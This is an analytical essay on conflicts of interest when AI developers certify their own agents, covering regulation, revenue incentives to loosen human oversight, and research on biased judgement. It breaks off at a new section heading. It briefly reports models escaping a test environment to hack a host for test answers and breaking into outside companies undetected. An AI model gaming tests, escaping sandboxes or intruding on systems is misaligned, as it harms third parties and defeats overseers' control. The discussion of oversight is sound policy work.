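# Conflicts of interest when AI developers certify their own systems as trustworthy

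## How AI developers judge and certify their own systems today

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves whether their systems are safe enough to sell and how closely people need to supervise them. They also earn more when they judge their systems favourably. This is a conflict of interest, because others rely on the companies' judgement and the financial interest tends to make that judgement less reliable. Aviation, banking and medicine have dealt with the same problem for decades. In AI, it has become more serious with the spread of agents, which take actions for their users rather than only answering questions.

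### Agents, oversight and loosening

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions. Suppose a bakery owner has one handle suppliers' invoices. In the first month, the agent checks each invoice against the delivery note and prepares a payment, which the owner approves by pressing a button. This approval is a form of human oversight, which is any check that a person makes on an agent. The owner could also watch the agent as it works, or review the bank statement on Friday and reverse any mistaken payments.

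After a month without a mistake, the owner changes a setting so that the agent pays anything under $200 by itself. This is a loosening, a decision to let an AI system act with less human oversight. The agent is no better than the day before, but a wrong payment now leaves the account before anyone has looked at it.

The developer shaped the owner's choice by building the setting, deciding whether it would be on or off for new customers, and telling the owner how reliable the agent is. A month of invoices gives the owner decent evidence of how the agent handles ordinary invoices, but almost none of how it would handle a clever forgery that turns up once in three years. For rare cases, the owner has to rely on the developer's word.

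### Three decisions that are easy to run together

An AI developer decides whether to release a model to customers, whether to declare the risk from its models low or at least acceptable, and whether to let a system act with fewer human checks. It can make each of these decisions separately. For example, a company can release an agent that asks permission for every action, then drop that requirement six months later without changing the underlying model. It can also keep a model from customers while its own staff give that model more and more unsupervised work.

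A verdict of low risk normally depends on safeguards, such as somebody monitoring what the model does. If the developer later loosens those safeguards, the verdict may become wrong even though nobody has withdrawn it.

Developers set out their judgements in a few kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card presents the test results for a particular model. In a risk report, the developer assesses how much risk its current models pose, and why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its safety framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.1, in effect from April 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and system cards when it releases models. The risk reports cover all publicly deployed models and any internal models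 that could pose significant further risk, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, Anthropic itself estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

Under this scheme, Anthropic commits to keeping its practice in line with the safeguards it has described, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes, generally in a later risk report. The scheme includes no separate document for announcing that a safeguard has been loosened, so readers outside the company may learn of the change months later.

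Anthropic's own experts draft the risk report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's scaling policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when a major part of the company's case is that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

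Anthropic also commits to external review, in which people it does not employ assess its evidence, but only if two conditions are met. The report must cover a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must omit so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's officers or governing bodies decide whether each condition holds. The terms of the review are fairly strong, since reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete text, and may publish their disagreements. On the standard timetable, however, they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have approved it.

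In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that developers across the industry who give outside assessors access to private information usually do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

### Who certifies, according to the law

Under self-certification, a product's maker declares that the product meets a standard, without needing an outsider to agree first. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets the maker's own staff decide on its behalf whether the product complies. Under outside certification, someone the maker does not employ must agree before the product counts as certified.

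As of December 2026, the law comes close to letting developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, certify their own systems, though it also requires them to publish information. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, set the pattern by requiring large developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework. According to Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois statute follow SB 53 closely. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes all three laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception that only Illinois requires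 an audit.

The Illinois audit comes closer to an outside verdict than anything else in these state laws. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. But the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'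 *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards, so a developer could pass by fully following a lax framework.

The Illinois text bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban therefore covers lying but probably not the statements of an honest expert whose judgement leans a little towards the employer's interest. Loosening controls also falls largely outside the duty to publish. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but it can switch off an approval step in an existing product without doing either. The developer's own framework determines how the company decides what counts as a substantial modification.

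The EU takes a similar approach. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. A developer of the most capable models that signs the code writes a safety framework, sets its own risk tiers, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can challenge that reasoning, but the company makes the first judgement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus forming around the duty to implement and publish safety frameworks.

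The US federal government has meanwhile gained a say over model releases, though no statute sets out how it should use that power. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The legal publication Just Security pointed out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold of danger. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration,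 it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only.

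Officials can stop a release. But if they say nothing about a model, outsiders can infer very little, because outsiders don't know what the officials tested or what would have counted as failing.

In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

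Congress has three bills before it that would go further, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ over who does the testing:

| Bill | Who would test | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
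| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before any release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal use as well as before release; most measures start after 18 months |

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers. Its independence depends partly on who pays it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers under the July version of the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the loosening of human oversight. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, order a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful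 human oversight".

### The argument against the developer's own verdict

Critics usually compare this arrangement to pupils marking their own homework. Brundage and colleagues make the comparison, as do Freedman and Hadfield (2026) in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Freedman and Hadfield build their case on events of July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had detected at the time. Freedman and Hadfield conclude that the public cannot know what developers have not disclosed. But the episode is also some evidence that developers sometimes disclose damaging findings voluntarily, since Anthropic could have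 kept quiet about the break-ins. Freedman also has a stake in the answer, because Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes laws creating independent verifiers.

Anthropic agrees with much of what the critics say. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient, and proposes that developers engage independent evaluators and that governments gain legal power to block dangerous deployments.

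The homework comparison runs several claims together. Applied to loosening, and set out so that each claim can be tested by itself, the argument is this:

1. A developer earns more when its agents need less human oversight.
2. Such an interest biases the judgement of whether oversight may fall.
3. Outsiders cannot correct for the bias from what the developer shows them.
4. Nothing else, such as reputation or liability, offsets the bias.

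Therefore the developer's own verdict is not sufficient reason to believe the system trustworthy.

An outsider has good reason to believe a statement of safety when the speaker would probably not have made it if it were false. As an invented example, suppose that half of the agents whose restrictions a developer considers loosening are safe enough, and that the developer approves 95 of every 100 safe ones. If it would also approve 60 of every 100 unsafe ones, an approval should raise an outsider's confidence that the agent is safe from 50% to only about 61%. If it would approve just 5 of every 100 unsafe ones, that confidence should rise to 95%. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that commercial interest raises the number of wrongly approved agents, which can happen without anybody lying. Premise 3 is that an outsider cannot see how much that number has risen, and premise 4 is that no other pressure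 brings it back down. Someone who rejects any one of the premises can resist the conclusion.

The developer's verdict may still be correct. In the example, most of the approved agents are safe even when the developer is careless, and the people who wrote the assessment may well understand the system better than anyone else does. The argument is only that a customer or regulator cannot rely on the verdict merely because the developer has given it.

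## Why the commercial value of AI agents rises as human oversight falls

The argument against relying on a developer's own verdict that its agents are trustworthy starts from the claim that the developer earns more when those agents need less human oversight. This claim is easy to support up to a point, because supervision takes people's time and delays work that the developer could charge for. Where that point lies depends on who suffers when an agent goes wrong.

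### How supervision costs the seller money

The most obvious cost of human oversight is the reviewer's time. If a clerk on $30 an hour takes ten minutes to check an agent's work, each check costs $5. If the agent also costs $5 a task, the clerk accounts for half of the customer's $10 bill. That share grows as agents get cheaper relative to clerks. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A cut of that size would bring the agent down to $3 a task and raise the clerk's share of the bill to about 63%. A customer looking for further savings will then look at the clerk. The developer can expect to receive some of the saving, because a customer who no longer pays for checking can afford a more expensive agent or more agents.

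Approval also slows the work. If an agent with an hour's work must stop six times for permission, and a busy reviewer takes ten minutes on average to answer, the job takes two hours. The customer could run more agents at once, but a reviewer who needs five minutes for each request can answer only twelve an hour. If every agent asks once an hour, one reviewer can keep twelve agents working. If nine in ten of those requests are approved automatically, the same reviewer can keep 120 working, and the developer can sell ten times as much without the customer hiring more reviewers.

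How much of this reaches the developer depends on how it charges. Developers commonly sell access to their models by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from an investment-research firm, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. An agent that reads files, edits them, runs tests and checks the results calls the model many times, so a customer's spending can grow with the number and length of the agent's tasks even if no more employees use the product. Anthropic also rents out an environment for running agents at $0.08 per active hour. Lobsterpack, a vendor's blog, notes that active hours exclude time an agent spends waiting for the user's confirmation. Anthropic would therefore charge for one hour of the two-hour job above.

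Eight cents is a small amount, and the customer still pays for all the tokens once the job resumes. Pauses cost the developer significant revenue only when customers never start a job because nobody has time to supervise it.

Some sellers charge by result instead. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolved without passing it to a person. At that price, an agent that resolves 600 of every 1,000 conversations brings in $594, and one that resolves 700 brings in $693. Charging by result has an advantage over charging by the token, which earns the seller just as much for useless work. But the seller also loses 99 cents whenever the agent hands over a case it could have closed by bluffing. And if the contract counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops writing, the seller earns as much from a customer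 who gave up as from one the agent helped.

### How much revenue depends on agents

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in an S-1, the filing that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra calculates that customers paying by use contributed 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%.

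The 79% is a poor measure of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from agents, because a firm that runs a simple chatbot on Claude also pays by use, while many subscribers run agents through their subscriptions. There is a firmer figure for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The analyst calls it the biggest driver of the company's growth. Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was about $19 billion at an annual rate, so Claude Code made up roughly an eighth of it. Customers also build their own agents on Anthropic's models, so the true share from agents is probably a good deal larger.

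Most office workers don't yet use AI agents as much as programmers do. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users use it for an average of 20 hours a week. Rijo reports that employers spend an average of less than $75 a month on each business user who doesn't write code. Anthropic offers these users Cowork, an agent that opens files and works through tasks across a person's applications. If they have to approve every click, they presumably won't give it 20 hours of work a week.

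Anthropic has strong reasons to want more usage. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) points out that many of the company's customers pay as they go without a long-term commitment, while its own contracts for computing power run for years and require minimum payments even for unused capacity. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. When the price of a task falls by 40%, a customer has to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount, which would require two-thirds more checking if a person had to check each one.

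More usage can be unprofitable in the short run. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts at much higher prices. While computing power is that scarce, an extra hour of unattended work by an agent may earn the company very little.

The premise also fits some lines of business better than others. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, competes with Claude Code, but OpenAI also has ChatGPT. According to Sacra, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI has tested advertisements in it. Income from those advertisements doesn't depend on whether anyone approves an agent's actions.

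### What customers do when they can choose

If customers find oversight a burden, they are likely to reduce it when they can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user told it to stop asking, a default that Anthropic changed in August 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

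The researchers think that users gradually come to trust the agent. That is plausible, but users who never trusted it may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the figure even if nobody's trust had changed.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But its own data on why users interrupted weaken that interpretation, because some interruptions, such as stopping an agent that has frozen, are hardly oversight. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because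 the user already had enough help to continue alone. The researchers add that experienced users may simply be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

Agents also become harder to watch as their work gets longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Among customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

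Looser supervision did not obviously make results worse. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded. Claude also classified the actions of customers' agents, labeling 73% as having a human in the loop and only 0.8% as irreversible. When the researchers checked these classifications, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high.

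Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than customers give them, and that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Both conclusions suit a company that charges by use. They may still be right, and the second is probably stronger, since a person who approves hundreds of trivial steps may not be reading them. But Anthropic holds the underlying records, and for privacy reasons even its researchers could not inspect them directly.

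### When it pays to drop a check that is worth keeping

This matters mainly when customers and developers drop checks that are worth more than they cost. A hypothetical example shows how that can happen.

Suppose again that checking a task costs $5. One task in a hundred contains an error that costs somebody $2,000, and the reviewer catches half of these errors. The average loss per task is $20 without checking and $10 with it. Each $5 check therefore saves $10 on average and is worth keeping.

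Now suppose the customer and the developer together bear only 30% of the losses, and other people bear the rest. For each task, the check saves them $3 and costs them $5. If they drop it, they are $2 better off and everyone else is $7 worse off, a net loss to society of $5 per task.

The general rule is that the two companies gain from keeping a check when

share of losses they bear × error rate × fraction of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

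For society the rule is the same with the first term left out. In the example, the two companies would keep the check only if they bore at least half of the losses. With their share fixed at 30%, the outcome depends on how reliable the agent is:

| Tasks with an error | Loss prevented per $5 check | Part that the two companies save | Should society keep the check? | Will the companies keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
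| 2% | $20 | $6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | $10 | $3 | Yes | No |
| 0.4% | $4 | $1.20 | No | No |

Both sides of the argument can agree that an agent that keeps improving will eventually warrant less supervision. On these numbers, however, the companies stop checking once the error rate falls below about 1.7%, whereas society would want them to keep checking until it fell below 0.5%.

The example also treats all tasks alike, which makes the conflict look worse than it often is. Suppose the companies can identify a risky tenth of tasks that contains 80% of the errors. Checking one of those tasks prevents an average loss of $80, of which the companies save $24, so they will pay $5 for the check. Checking one of the other tasks prevents an average loss of only about $2.20, so it isn't worth doing. The companies' interests now fully match the public's, even though they still bear only 30% of the losses.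 This is the strongest argument for letting customers drop blanket approval and keep it only for actions such as payments or deletions. However, someone has to know which tasks are risky, and the developer is the most likely to know.

### Why the profitable amount of oversight is not zero

Customers also pay for control. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, together making up 74% of its revenue. Companies of that size have auditors and data to protect, and Anthropic sells them security and administrative controls along with the model. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Finance directors who know of that case will want a person to approve an agent's spending, or at least a limit on it.

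A bad enough failure could also drive customers away, and the pay-as-you-go contracts that make usage valuable make leaving easy. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Even if the developer kept the full $2 the two companies gain in the example, it would need more than 800 million unchecked tasks to make up for losing one such customer.

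In the example, the companies would keep the check if each uncaught error cost them $400 in lost sales on top of their share of the damage. But customers can only punish errors they hear about. If they hear about one in four, each error they hear about has to cost the companies $1,600 in lost sales to have the same effect.

Hidden failures are a problem with agents, because Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before anybody noticed. It isn't clear that customers react strongly even when they find out. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter in which the break-ins came to light, down from 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer on AI (Mowshowitz, 2026), attributes the slowdown mostly to rivals' better models and to problems with Anthropic's own. Nobody knows what growth would have been without the break-ins, but this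 quarter is at least weak evidence that a public failure need not be ruinous.

### Third parties, rivals and the customer's information

The private interest of an AI agent's buyer matches the public interest most closely when the buyer bears the loss, can see it happening and can easily restore human oversight. A bakery owner whose agent pays invoices is close to this case. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the bakery loses the money, so the owner has a strong reason to set a sensible limit on automatic payments. If the same agent emails the bakery's customer list to a stranger, most of the harm falls on people who never chose the agent and had no say in how closely it was supervised.

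Companies are also likely to bear a smaller share of the losses as the harm grows, because no company can lose more than it has. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A company deciding whether to keep a check against a very rare disaster may therefore count only a small part of the damage.

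Competition pushes developers toward whatever customers already care about. If customers bear all the losses in the example, an agent with the check is worth $5 a task more to them than one without it, and a developer that drops the check will lose sales to one that keeps it. If customers bear only the 30%, the agent without the check is worth $2 a task more to them, and a developer that keeps the check has to cut its price or lose work to competitors. Customers can switch quickly, since companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new versions come out, according to Sacra.

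A developer's good intentions only partly counter this pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. It could therefore accept a lower profit to keep a check that protects outsiders, but it could not make its customers do the same. If they left for a less careful rival, the outsiders would be no safer. Mowshowitz sees this reasoning in Anthropic's approach to slowing down AI development, and he expects the company to do most of the slowing only if the rest of the industry does too. Adding an approval step is a much smaller change, but the first developer to do it faces the same problem.

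Even a customer that bears the full loss from errors can wrongly drop the check if it has the wrong error rate. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the developer, in good faith, estimates it at 0.4%. The customer calculates that the check would save $4 per task and cost $5, so it drops the check and loses a net $5 per task on average. It will be slow to discover the mistake. The chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 tasks is 37% if the true rate is 1% and 67% if it is 0.4%, so a clean record at that stage is weak evidence of which rate is right.

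## What a conflict of interest is and how it bends honest judgement

A developer that puts its agent's error rate at 0.4% when the true rate is 1% may have made an honest mistake. If developers had no stake in the answer, some would guess too low and others too high, and the mistakes would roughly cancel out. A conflict of interest tends to push them all in one direction. This can happen even when nobody lies, and psychologists have run many experiments to find out how.

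### Two definitions

The term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, trace the first court case to use it in roughly today's sense to 1949, and they know of no ordinary English dictionary with an entry before 1971. The philosopher Michael Davis defines a person as having a conflict of interest if they have to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than it should be.

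A baker who praises the bakery's own bread meets only the second condition, because nobody has asked the baker to judge bread for them. An AI developer that runs an advertisement is in much the same position. It also meets the first condition when a customer uses the error rate it reports to decide which actions need approval, or when a state lets it decide which risks are acceptable. Knowing to discount a seller's claims is enough protection for customers when they can taste the bread, but not when the claim is about a failure that happens once in three years.

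In 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished the primary interest a professional is there to serve from secondary interests such as money. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, builds on his work and defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. For a developer assessing its own agent, the primary interest is an accurate verdict for the people who rely on it, and the secondary interest is revenue.

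Revenue, like any secondary interest, is objectionable only when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision. Ambition, recognition and loyalty to friends are secondary interests too, but people who write conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more.

On both definitions, a conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation, so it exists even if the person judges perfectly. According to Davis and Johnston, lawyers regularly run into conflicts, and the profession censures only those who go ahead without dealing with them.

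### What the term leaves out

Bias is a skew in judgement, and it often has nothing to do with anyone's interests. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that the staff who attack a developer's systems to find weaknesses are mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. They would miss other failures even if the company had no profit motive.

Corruption involves knowingly giving a false judgement in exchange for a benefit. Experts with nothing at stake can disagree about what the same test results mean, so a developer's optimism is not by itself evidence of a conflict of interest.

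An agent behaves badly towards its user if it favours its maker, for example by steering shoppers to its developer's products. This is a separate problem from the conflict of interest in certification, which concerns the developer's verdict on the agent and would remain even if the agent served its user faithfully.

The definition can also be applied too broadly. Harvard's Ash Center describes how Archon Fung and Thompson objected to a rule that barred an education economist from working on federal student loan policy because the economist, like tens of millions of other Americans, had a student loan. Rules this strict exclude capable people and discredit sensible rules.

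### Shares, access and competition

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has to decide whether an agent may run without approvals. The engineer owns shares worth several years' salary and sincerely believes that the company makes the world safer. The shares alone create a conflict of interest. The belief doesn't remove that conflict and may create another. Shackel's *The Role of Intellectual Beliefs and Professional Culture* treats beliefs as a potential source of conflicts in their own right.

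If every belief counted as a conflict of interest, anyone with an opinion would have one. A reasonable limit is to count only beliefs that give a person a stake in the answer. An engineer's belief that agents are generally reliable is just an opinion, which test results can change. But an engineer who believes the world will suffer if the company falls behind has a reason to want good test results, and would still have that reason after selling their shares in the company.

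A non-profit evaluator that accepts no money from developers can also have a conflict of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access. An evaluator with no models to test will soon have trouble raising money, so it has much the same reason to protect its access as a paid evaluator has to protect its fee.

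Ordinary independence rules don't fully deal with the conflict that arises when a developer controls an evaluator's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators at least keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties and any payment or other reward that depends on the outcome. Access that a developer can withdraw after an unwelcome report is close to such a reward. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of this work. The conflict would be much milder if the developer could not end the access at will.

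A safety team at a company racing its rivals is a harder case. The team may believe that it can do useful safety work only if the company keeps up, and that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which either of two duties could plausibly come first. For example, a doctor may have to choose between keeping a patient's infection confidential and protecting somebody the patient could infect. The team could say that it faces a conflict of obligation.

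When a developer's team decides whether to release an AI agent despite its risks, what rivals will do is relevant, and the team can weigh it openly. But rivals are irrelevant to how often the agent deletes files it should have kept, so the team should arrive at the same number whether the company is ahead or behind. A wish to release the agent can still lower the team's estimate. And because the team sees releasing the agent as its duty, and release also brings the company revenue, even the team's own members may not know which of the two influenced them.

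### How honest people reach the wrong answer

A conflict of interest can bend honest judgement by leading people to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. An engineer who sees an agent fail a test may spend the afternoon looking for a bug in the test. If the agent passes, the engineer goes on to the next task. Each step is honest, but over a year the engineer will throw out many more false failures than false passes. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory called moral seduction to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them.

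In the best-known experiments on this, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a traffic accident. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for coming close. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and legal fees mounted until they did. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across a series of these experiments, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average almost twice the drivers'.

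*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment that changed only the order of events. Some participants learned their role before reading the case, while others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the case and made their predictions. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, but pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, apparently because knowing which conclusion would suit them changed how they read the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A developer's employees are always in the first group's position, because they know whose agent they are evaluating before they see any results.

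The effect on settlements has not replicated well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well each hypothesis accounts for the data, favoured no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems to overstate the result.

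Stronger evidence shows that taking a side shifts people's predictions. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court case as the government's lawyer, the opposing lawyer or a judge. More than 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with less than 20% of the opposing lawyers. Most of them had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Because the roles were assigned at random, the two groups should have made similar predictions, so the gap shows bias whatever the right answer was.

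In two semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students that they should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder made no detectable difference. Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that people who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, at least in the laboratory. Among 49 pairs of business students, it cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested the exercise on 468 law students. It reduced the bias in their predictions of the verdict but not in their views of what settlement would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky also cite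 a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which the exercise failed. The researchers in that study suspected that lawyers are more invested in a real case, so their judgement is harder to change. The same is probably true of people who have spent a year building an agent.

### Auditors, and whether money is the cause

Conflicts of interest may sway professionals as well as beginners such as law students. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five accounting problems without a clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company whose accounting they were judging had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

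This difference is modest, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. Both groups also rejected the company's accounting most of the time. But the groups differed only in the description of an imaginary client, whereas a real auditor may have worked with the client for years and want to keep the business.

In a second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. The advisers privately estimated the company's value and earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates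 by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some only a small payment with the hope of more business from the client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates, though with only 56 advisers spread over six conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their clients.

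That complicates the premise that a developer's commercial interest biases its judgement, because working for one side may matter more than being paid for a particular result. The developer's judgement is still suspect, since its staff work for it however they are paid. But taking away the safety staff's shares may remove less of the bias than one might hope, and an outside evaluator on a fixed fee could come to favour the company that hired it.

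### Whether it helps to disclose the conflict

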